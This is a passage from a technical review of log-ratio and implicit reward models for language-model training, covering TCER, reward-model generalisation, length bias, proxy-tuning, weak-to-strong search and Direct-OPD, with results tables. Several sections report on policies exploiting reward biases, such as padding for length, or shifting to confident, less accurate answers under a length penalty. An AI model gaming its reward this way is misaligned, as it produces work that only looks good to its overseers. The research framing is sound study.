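In these two texts, TCER recovered no more praised lines than the endogenous reward did, and the correction alone did slightly worse. Two texts are too few to outweigh an average over 10,000, but they show what kinds of line score well. In the English story, an unpraised line of dialogue, "The rest of us have feelings too, you know," had both the highest TCER reward and the largest correction, 1.52. Two plain lines congratulating the hero had corrections of about 1, while a praised line describing his power had a slightly negative correction.

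The Chinese text is similar. The largest correction, 0.62, went to an unpraised remark that a description was vivid and funny, and the title had a larger correction than any praised line. The commentary quotes several long passages from the child's essay, including a description of sunlight falling on a grandmother as she cooks. These are the most literary lines in the text, but the correction lowered each of their scores by more than 2.

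Blank lines have a large effect on such comparisons, and in the English story they account for the apparently strong support for the quality claim. The average correction there is 0.40 for the praised lines and −1.2 for the others, but two of the unpraised lines are empty, and one of them has a correction of −20.4. Without the two empty lines, the average for the unpraised lines is 0.45, slightly higher than for the praised ones. If we compare only the lines of commentary in the Chinese text, leaving out headings, quotations and labels, the averages are 0.32 for praised lines and 0.35 for the rest.

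Low scores for headings, labels and blank lines could also explain part of the result for the 10,000 texts. Judges asked for brilliant sentences will rarely choose such lines, so a reward that merely scored them low would appear to recognise good writing. Wang, Hou and colleagues count this treatment of empty lines as an advantage of TCER, and it may well help in training. But it concerns layout, and a specialist trained on examples with more blank lines might not produce it.

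## How reliable are likelihood-ratio rewards on unfamiliar text?

Likelihood-ratio rewards tend to perform poorly on new wording. In the best-controlled comparison so far, they ranked reworded answers less accurately than conventional reward models built from the same language models. Results on new subjects are mixed, and the ratio did better on code. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained on preferred and rejected answers, so only some of it applies to φ. Text length can also distort the ranking, and the direction of the distortion depends on whether the token scores are summed or averaged.

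### Explicit and implicit reward models

The usual alternative to a likelihood ratio is an explicit reward model. As a language model reads a prompt and an answer, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden representation. An explicit reward model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. An implicit reward model uses DPO's log ratio as the score instead.

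Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models using Gemma and Mistral. When the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs, practically a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit reward's drop in accuracy was modest, though, averaging 3% and reaching 7% at most.

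They also used each type of reward to label a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's new answers for two more rounds of DPO. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards, but only to 11.1% with implicit ones.

The two types had different learning rates and numbers of training passes in that study. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same language models, with the same pairs, loss function, learning rate and number of passes. Both learned to rank more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so any difference on new text had to come from how they generalise.

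### Why the ratio depends on particular words

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair of answers changes the score of some other answer. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that training leaves the hidden representations fixed and changes only the final layer. The explicit score of the new answer then changes in proportion to

h(new) · h(preferred) − h(new) · h(rejected)

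where h is the hidden representation of a prompt and answer, and the dot product is large when two representations point the same way. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer gains as well, even if it shares no words with it.

The implicit score depends on the words themselves. To find its change, take each token a of the new answer together with each token b of the preferred answer, and multiply the similarity of their contexts by

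ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

Here P is the model's probability, and the overlap is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts. The change in score is proportional to the total over all such combinations minus the same total for the rejected answer.

When the two tokens are the same, ρ is positive. When they differ, ρ can be negative, especially if each token would fit well in the other's place. Training that raises the score of "yes" can therefore lower the score of a synonym such as "certainly".

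Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers, an implicit reward model can learn its training pairs perfectly and still have exactly 50% accuracy on words that were not in those pairs. An explicit reward model can rank the new words correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

A further experiment tested the idea without freezing the representations. Each prompt asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers always agreed. Both types of reward model reached 100% accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%.

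An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit models almost always scored the wrong answer higher, which is worse than the 50% expected if they had not generalised at all. This may be because half of the rejected training answers began with "My judgement", while the paraphrased preferred answers began with "My response". The implicit models would have been trained to give a low score to "My" at the start of an answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the ratio depends on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

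### Reworded answers and new subjects

The larger experiments used six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs each type ranked correctly.

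| Test pairs | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
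| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

With chat training, the explicit model beat the implicit one on paraphrased answers in all 18 comparisons. But paraphrasing lowered the scores of the two types by almost the same amount, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and the implicit models were already about 10 points behind on the original test answers. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to wording too, since unseen test answers also use different words from the training answers. That is plausible, but it means the chat results mostly show a general weakness on new answers rather than a special weakness on paraphrases.

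The contrast is sharper in mathematics. The maths-trained implicit models got 97.2% on new pairs from RewardMATH, the dataset they were trained on. On another set of mathematics problems they got 51.5%, while the explicit models got 98.8%. Surprisingly, the chat-trained implicit models got 73.7% on that second set, better than the maths-trained ones, perhaps because the maths-trained models had learned surface features of RewardMATH's solutions. Razin and colleagues count the second set as a change of wording, although the two datasets could differ in other ways too.

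On code, the implicit reward models did better than the explicit ones, whichever dataset they were trained on. Nobody has explained why, and Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work. When models trained on mathematics judged chat, both types did slightly worse than chance, so the comparison between them hardly matters.

Explicit reward models also did better on Zhou and Li's style benchmark. Of two Tulu 3 reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, the explicit one was right in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO ratio in 55.4%. On writing prompts, the figures were 62.4% and 56.0%.

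### Is the ratio worse because writing is harder than judging?

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model is also a text generator. Raising the reward of a correct answer means raising its probability, so the model seems to need to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. If writing them is harder, the ratio should be the less accurate reward signal.

Razin and colleagues reject this explanation. They prove that a log ratio can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a trillion, the model can rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one. The same property gives "susurrated" a high φ although the specialist rarely writes it.

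They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but never wrote a correct route themselves.

The explicit reward model kept its advantage even when it averaged the representations of all tokens instead of using only that of the finished answer, so the ratio's dependence on representations partway through the answer does not explain the gap. Dropping the reference model from the implicit reward did not remove the advantage either. The dependence on wording therefore seems to come from using log-probabilities as scores, and subtracting a base model's log-probabilities probably would not remove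 it.

### A repair that needs right and wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, keep the log ratio but change how the model learns it. In the method of Yuan and colleagues, the label for a right or wrong answer constrains only the total over the whole solution, so many different divisions of that total among the tokens fit the training data equally well. Gao and colleagues apply the label after every token. The score after t tokens is

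β × (sum of the first t log ratios) / t

and training pushes it above a fixed margin throughout a solution that ends correctly, and below minus that margin throughout one that ends incorrectly. This doesn't assume that every step in a correct solution is right. It teaches the model how often solutions that begin in a certain way end well.

The reward models were trained on solutions in one format and tested on ProcessBench, where the task is to find errors in solutions written in another. With Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the repair raised the score from 25.4 to 39.1, about level with the explicit model Q-RM at 38.2. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the score rose from 42.2 to 45.6. The improvements were much smaller, 3.0 and 0.1 points, when the task was only to choose among solutions in the familiar format. An ordinary ratio can therefore perform well on familiar text even though its token scores are unreliable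 on other text.

The difference also appeared in reinforcement learning with the smaller model. GRPO with a reward for correct answers averaged 14.5 on mathematics benchmarks. Adding DPO's token scores lowered the average to 14.0, while adding the repaired scores instead raised it to 16.3. However, the repair, like PRIME's updates, cannot be used for writing.

### Does a specialist fine-tuned on examples have the same weakness?

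Nobody has run these tests on an SFT specialist, but the formula for ρ also covers SFT if we leave out the rejected answer. The table shows how one small training step on the base model changes log-probabilities in the fiction example, up to a common factor in each column. We assume fixed hidden representations and the same context throughout.

| Word | SFT on "murmured" | Training to prefer "murmured" to "said" |
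|---|---|---|
| said | −0.26 | −0.40 |
| replied | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| murmured | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| susurrated | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Preference training treats "replied" and "susurrated" alike because neither appears in the pair, so the ratio cannot rank words absent from the training data. SFT separates them by rarity. It lowers the raw score of every word other than "murmured" in proportion to that word's current probability, so the common alternatives lose the most. The φ of "susurrated" therefore rises more than that of "replied", although the example provides no evidence about either word.

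Real fine-tuning also changes the hidden representations, so the probabilities of related words can rise together. As we saw earlier, training on one medical specialty raised the probability of terms from the others. A specialist's φ therefore probably depends less on individual words than the simplified algebra suggests, but no one has measured how much this helps.

A fiction reward needs some sensitivity to wording, because two sentences with the same meaning can differ greatly as prose. That sensitivity is more worrying in medicine or law, where a correct statement in unfamiliar words should still score well.

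There is less reason to expect the good results on code to carry over to a specialist trained on novels. UltraFeedback at least contains comparisons between better and worse answers, while a specialist trained on novels learns nothing about which programs work. Its φ on a program would mostly reflect side effects of fine-tuning.

The problem should grow as training moves the policy's outputs away from the specialist's own text, so checking φ only on that text before reinforcement learning begins would miss it.

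### How stable are token scores during training?

Zhao and colleagues measured stability in two experiments, only one of which tracked the log ratio. In the original run, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on 2,000 examples and scored the tokens of 200 texts at 15 checkpoints. The overlap mentioned earlier, between the top-scoring 20% of tokens early in training and at the end, was 56%. Two random selections would overlap by 20%, so the early scores were informative but still changed considerably by the end of training.

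The other experiment trained a model with the paper's own method, Se-DPO, using LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of the full model. It tracked "credit", a weight that a small network calculates from the size of a token's log ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. The overlap was only 33.6%, and the correlation with the final ranking started at 0.493. These lower figures describe the learned weights in a different training run, so they don't measure the stability of the log ratio.

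The 56% figure is more relevant to φ, though it also comes from preference training. It suggests that a specialist saved halfway through fine-tuning could emphasise noticeably different words from the finished one. A developer could check this by fine-tuning two specialists on different halves of the corpus and comparing their φ on the same texts.

The score of a whole text is probably steadier than the score of a single token. Zhao and colleagues found that the fluctuations at neighbouring tokens were almost uncorrelated (correlation below 0.05). Independent errors largely cancel in an average, and over 400 tokens the error would be about a twentieth of that for a single token. This favours scoring larger units of text. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also describes token-level scores as noisy and works with whole turns of a conversation.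 But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as a high φ for every heading.

### Why length distorts the score

Summed log-probabilities favour short texts because an extra token can never raise the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that DPO can favour shorter answers for this reason. But DPO subtracts a reference model's log-probabilities, and the resulting log-ratio for a token can be positive, so this argument doesn't show whether DPO's reward favours shorter or longer answers.

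Summed ratios are often biased towards long answers. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this as a known problem with DPO. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the ratio to label a model's own answers as winners and losers, and the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer.

Whether longer text raises or lowers the sum of φ depends on which model writes it, since φ averages above zero on the specialist's text and below zero on the base model's. In the fiction example, ten lines of dialogue add about 1.7 to the sum if the specialist writes them and subtract about 1.3 if the base model does. A policy that starts as the specialist is therefore rewarded for writing more from the first update.

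The training data can also add a bias. *Bootstrapping* attributes the length bias mainly to human annotators who prefer longer answers. An SFT specialist can acquire a similar bias if its training examples are longer than the base model's usual answers, because it learns to end texts later. The end-of-text token then has a negative φ wherever the specialist would normally continue.

### What averaging fixes and distorts

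Dividing by the number of tokens stops small scores from adding up. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report from November, describes DPO training that uses the average for this reason, with β = 5. In a 500-token answer, dividing 5 by the length gives each token a weight of 0.01, the same as with the β = 0.01 that Razin and colleagues used.

Averaging also creates new incentives. Suppose a 100-token story has an average log π_s of −1 and an average φ of 0.2, and the policy adds 100 tokens of predictable padding with averages of −0.5 and 0.05.

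| Reward | Story | Story with padding | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log π_s | −100 | −150 | Story |
| Average log π_s | −1.00 | −0.75 | With padding |
| Sum of φ | 20 | 25 | With padding |
| Average φ | 0.20 | 0.125 | Story |

A new passage raises the sum of φ whenever its own total is positive, but it raises the average only if its own average is higher than that of the text so far. Rewarding the average therefore discourages padding and, equally, a sound but unremarkable ending after a distinctive opening. TCER averages both log π_s and a gated φ, so such an ending moves its two terms in opposite directions.

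Averages are also noisier for short texts. If the errors are independent, the average for a 25-token answer has twice as much error as the average for a 100-token answer. A method that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates will pick short answers too often because their scores vary more.

Averaging over tokens has had mixed results in practice. *SimPO* (2024) reports that it clearly improved DPO in only one setting, where the preference data had a strong length bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that it reduces length exploitation but can make models worse at following instructions.

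Developers can instead subtract a penalty for length. In *Bootstrapping*, this changed the average length difference between winners and losers from 1,031 characters to −21. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The answers became shorter as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. In training without the penalty, both stayed at their original levels.

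Their reward came from an explicit model, so the result may not hold for φ. If it does, a policy that can no longer gain from length might gain from headings or stock phrases instead. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere. They recommend measuring several traits, including length, confidence and sycophancy, in text the trained policy generates.

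## Can the ratio from one pair of models improve a different model?

Yes, a different model can improve even when it is already better than both models in the pair. A small specialist and its base model score text from a third, often larger model, and the scores guide the third model's training or its choice of words. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where the small specialists had learned from checked answers.

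### A target with three models

Let π_0 be the third model's probabilities. Training now maximises

average of φ − α × KL(policy ‖ third model)

where φ still comes from the small pair and α is the weight of the penalty. The best policy has the usual exponential form:

π ∝ π_0 × (π_s/π_b)^(1/α)

If the third model is the base model and α = 1, π_0 cancels π_b and the result is the specialist. With a different third model, nothing cancels, so the result is generally a model the developer doesn't have yet.

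Suppose two characters in the fiction example are shouting across a noisy factory. The small models don't adjust their probabilities for this context, but the larger model does, so it rarely writes "murmured".

| Next word | Larger model | Specialist ÷ base | Target, α = 1 | Target, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 0.800 | 0.71 | 0.722 | 0.563 |
| replied | 0.190 | 0.99 | 0.238 | 0.257 |
| murmured | 0.010 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.124 |
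| susurrated | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.055 |

With α = 1, "murmured" follows about 4% of the shouted lines, whereas the specialist would use it for 30%, so the larger model's verbs still mostly fit the scene. With α = 0.5, the two whispering verbs together follow 18% of the shouted lines, because a weak penalty lets the ratio from the small pair override the larger model's predictions.

The third model may also have already learned what fine-tuning taught the specialist. If it wrote exactly like the specialist, the target at α = 1 would be the λ = 2 policy described earlier, which exaggerates the effect of that fine-tuning.

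By DPO's algebra, if the specialist is the best policy for some reward under a penalty of weight β, then the target is the third model's best policy for the same reward under a penalty of weight αβ. At α = 1, the target is what the third model would have become with the same reward and penalty.

This holds for whole texts. The correction W for later tokens was always 1 at λ = 1 with two models, but with a third model it can differ from 1 even at α = 1, because the third model continues texts differently from the base model. The token-by-token methods below ignore W, so they only approximate the target.

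### Adding the ratio while a model writes

The first methods used the formula without training the third model. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) started with the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At every token, they adjusted its log-probabilities by adding the log ratio between the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its pretrained version. They called this emulated fine-tuning.

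Across three model families, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small fine-tuned model and a large one, as judged by GPT-4. Helpfulness improved more when the ratio came from the large models and the starting probabilities came from a small one. This suggests that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and style mostly from fine-tuning, as the studies of boosted tokens also found.

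Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and called it proxy-tuning. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair, they closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model and its chat version.

The results were less impressive for a domain specialist, CodeLlama-7B-Python, which its developers made by training Llama 2 further on code. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts solved a programming problem.

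| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B specialist alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B model alone | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B model with the ratio | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 70B model alone | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B model with the ratio | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B model trained on code itself | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The ratio improved both larger models, but the small specialist alone did better in three of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that extra general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. The last row shows that code training could have improved the 70B model much more than the small pair's ratio did.

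Ordinary SFT specialists did better on narrower tasks. A 7B model fine-tuned on example answers scored 55.8% on trivia questions and 40.6% on arithmetic word problems. The 70B model guided by the specialist's ratio scored 62.7% and 53.9%. So a ratio learned only from good examples can help a larger model outperform the specialist, at least where answers are short and checkable.

The ratio also improved a model much stronger than the pair. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on recent news articles, which raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the news from 28.4% to 37.2%. The ratio between this model and its base raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had retrieved the articles specifically for the test questions.

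### Weak-to-strong search

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used φ to choose between passages instead of changing the probability of each token. The large model writes several short continuations of each of its current drafts. The small pair scores every extended draft by its total log ratio so far, and the search keeps the best few and repeats. With four drafts and four five-token continuations of each, the pair scores sixteen candidates per round.

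This relies on the running total to forecast the final score. The forecast is only approximate, because the identity behind it assumes that the small base model will write the rest of the text, and here the large model does.

In the first experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to write positive film reviews and to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned it on preferred and rejected answers, then applied DPO, and took the ratio between the models from these two stages. The pair guided models with up to 8 billion parameters. In summarisation, the search clearly beat emulated fine-tuning and picking the best of 16 finished answers, and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the larger models. In film reviews, emulated fine-tuning with a well-chosen weight did better where it could be used, perhaps because changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough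 to make a review positive.

They then guided chat models with an existing pair, Zephyr-7B-beta and the SFT model its DPO training started from. On AlpacaEval 2, Zephyr-7B-beta alone wins 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the SFT model alone wins 7.5%, after adjustment for length. The table shows the guided models' win rates on the same measure.

| Guided model | Alone | Emulated fine-tuning | Best of 4 or 16 answers | Search |
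|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 |

The pair improved models that were far better than either model in it. Choosing among finished answers accounts for about half of the gain or more. Emulated fine-tuning, which uses the same ratio to alter a model's probabilities directly, made both Llama 2 models slightly worse, so the ratio can hurt a strong model this way even if it helps when used to rank that model's own passages.

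In a preliminary experiment in the appendix, Zhou and colleagues used PPO to train two larger models to write positive reviews, with the GPT-2 pair's log ratio as the reward. The trained models scored higher than the tuned GPT-2 from that pair. They learned faster and reached higher scores when they received the reward every few tokens instead of once at the end. But producing positive reviews is an easy goal, and GPT-2 had learned it from preferences between better and worse answers. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the reference could be a plain pretrained model, as it would be for many domain specialists.

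### Direct-OPD: training on a small model's improvement

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, turned the three-model target into a full training method for mathematics. Reinforcement learning requires the model in training to write many long solutions, which takes much less compute for a small model. To save compute, they use the log ratio between a small model after reinforcement learning and the same model before it as the reward for a larger student.

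The student generates a solution, and at each position the small pair scores the student's 16 most probable tokens. Each token's log ratio is weighted by the student's probability for that token, so a word like "susurrated" has little effect as long as the student gives it a low probability. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, a token gets no credit for its effect on later tokens. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point.

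Because the scale of the log ratios varies from pair to pair, α needs adjusting during training. Feng and colleagues raise α by 1% after an update if the average score is positive and lower it by 1% if it is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5.

The main pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on two years of the AIME competition, with 32 attempts at each problem.

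| Model | AIME 2024 | After Direct-OPD | AIME 2025 | After Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 28.5 | – | 24.0 | – |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | – | 37.5 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The last two students were better than the small teacher from the start and still improved. When R1-Distill-7B was instead trained to match the teacher's probabilities by ordinary on-policy distillation, its AIME 2024 score fell to about 50, close to the teacher's. Subtracting the small base model evidently removed much of what made the teacher harmful to imitate. The two Qwen3 students also improved without their most probable tokens overlapping much more with the teacher's, which suggests that they were not just learning to imitate it.

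The method takes little compute once the small pair exists. Training Qwen3-1.7B with it took about four hours on eight GPUs. Feng and colleagues also compared the full process, including training the small model, with direct reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-7B. Training the 1.5B model for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, half as long as training the 7B model. Transferring the result gave the 7B model a better score than training it directly for the same number of steps.

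Feng and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, trained their own teachers without the KL penalty that DPO's derivation requires, so the theory doesn't fully explain this success.

### A separate test with larger students

*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Direct-OPD with a Qwen3-4B teacher and three larger students from the same family. The teacher averaged 56.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks and 55.4 on five programming tests.

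| Student | Before | Ordinary distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 41.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, programming | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, programming | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 57.5 |

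Direct-OPD beat ordinary distillation in all six settings and outscored the teacher in three. These students were larger than the teacher but started with much lower scores, especially in mathematics, so this was an easier test than improving a student that already outscored the teacher.

Hou and colleagues' own method adds a checkpoint from the middle of the teacher's training. At each position, it compares how the teacher's preferences changed in the first half of training with how they changed in the second. The student receives the full log ratio if the two changes point the same way, a partial signal if they partly agree, and nothing if they point in opposite directions. This raised Direct-OPD's scores by 1.2 to 2.7 points.

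The check needs no labels, so a developer could try it on an SFT specialist by saving one checkpoint halfway through fine-tuning. It would probably not remove a consistent heading style, though, because the style would become more probable in both halves of training.

### Extrapolating the hidden representations

A model's probabilities are only the last product of its computation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, measure what reinforcement learning changed in the hidden representations instead. At every layer, they subtract the original model's representation of the student's text from the teacher's. The student then learns to match

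teacher's representation + (λ − 1) × (teacher's − original's)

In the method, called RIDE, the student copies the teacher's representations at λ = 1. At λ = 1.25, its target is a quarter of the change beyond them.

The RIDE paper argues that the final step from representations to token scores hides much of the change between the two models. In one model pair, 80% of the change in the last layer, measured by its squared size, lay in directions that contributed only 30% of the change in the token scores. A log ratio also depends on which token the student happened to write, and extrapolation amplifies this noise. By contrast, RIDE's target is fixed once the text is fixed.

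They tested four teachers, each with a student that started from the teacher's original model. RIDE's average mathematics score was higher than the teacher's all four times, by 0.3 to 1.1 points, although three of these leads were within the normal variation between runs. ExOPD, which extrapolates the log ratio, did much worse with the same λ. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, it scored 48.8, compared with 66.1 for RIDE and 62.8 for the untrained student. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains for ExOPD at λ = 1.25, so results with the log ratio seem to depend heavily on the setup.

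To test whether the direction mattered, Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the change in one pair with a random vector of the same length. The real direction scored 56.4, the random vector 55.0, and copying the teacher 54.5. The real direction therefore helps, but part of the small gain over copying the teacher may come from moving the target in any direction.

RIDE doesn't yet work across different models. It requires the student, teacher and original model to share a representation space, and a larger model's representations usually have a different number of entries. The log ratio carries less information, but any models that can score the text can supply it.

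### What limits the transfer?

Most of these methods require the models to share a vocabulary. If the larger model splits "murmured" into two tokens and the small pair treats it as one, the models have no common token whose probabilities can be combined. Weak-to-strong search avoids this problem because the small pair can divide the finished text into its own tokens before scoring it. A reward for a whole text, such as TCER's average, could work the same way, but it would assign credit to individual words less precisely.

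A harder problem is that the small pair may not be able to score the larger model's writing reliably. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on solutions of up to 2,000 or 6,000 tokens. With the longer limit, the model moved further in the direction that the pair rewarded, but its accuracy after 40 updates was lower, at 45.6 against 48.8. They suspect that the small models' log ratios become large and unreliable late in a solution, where the text is least like their training data. They also found that a higher average reward sometimes went with lower accuracy, so a developer can't judge progress from the reward alone.

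Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities cancels errors that the specialist shares with the base model, but errors introduced by fine-tuning still carry over to the larger model. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If both small models choose the wrong one 60% of the time, the ratio is 1 for both answers and the larger model's probabilities don't change. If fine-tuning instead raised the wrong answer's probability from 10% to 50%, its odds became nine times higher. At α = 1, a larger model that was wrong 5% of the time would then be wrong 32% of the time.

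The ratio can transfer a specialist's formatting habits to a larger model. In the arithmetic experiments of Liu and colleagues, the specialist's training examples put four hash signs before each final answer. More than 99.7% of the guided models' answers did the same, although the larger models were not trained on those examples. Headings that a fiction specialist uses often could transfer just as easily.

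### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor and surpasses it. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The experiments above suggest that the supervisor doesn't have to be better than the student, as long as the supervisor's training changed it in a way that also helps the student.

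Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, argue that this condition can fail, because an improvement for a weak model may not be one for a strong model. For example, a small model might learn to write out every step of a multiplication, which would only slow down a model that multiplies reliably. They therefore use a program that checks answers to set the training goal, and use the weak pair only to speed up learning. They enlarge the component of the update from the checked answers that lies along the weak model's change, even when it points in the opposite direction. In that case, the student moves away from the weak teacher faster.

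The student matched its teacher with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO needed, then outperformed it. In another experiment, four small specialists guided one larger student, which eventually outperformed each specialist in that specialist's domain. A weak pair used this way can't pull the student towards a goal the checker doesn't support, but the method can't be used for writing.

Direct-OPD trains the student without a checker, but the small teacher had already learned from one that used an answer key. The ratio between the teacher and its base model reflects only what that feedback changed. Transferring such feedback is easier than judging work that no one can check, so the results provide little evidence about whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one on problems beyond its own understanding.

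In writing, the corresponding judgement comes from whoever chose the example texts, and the small pair can pass on only the distinctions it learned. A small specialist may learn how good novelists handle dialogue without learning how they prepare a twist ten chapters ahead. Its φ would then improve a larger model's dialogue at most, and might penalise an odd detail that the twist depends on. Nobody seems to have trained a larger model on φ from a small writing specialist. An experiment that did so should compare the trained model with both the small specialist and the original larger model, because in programming the small specialist was often the best of the three.
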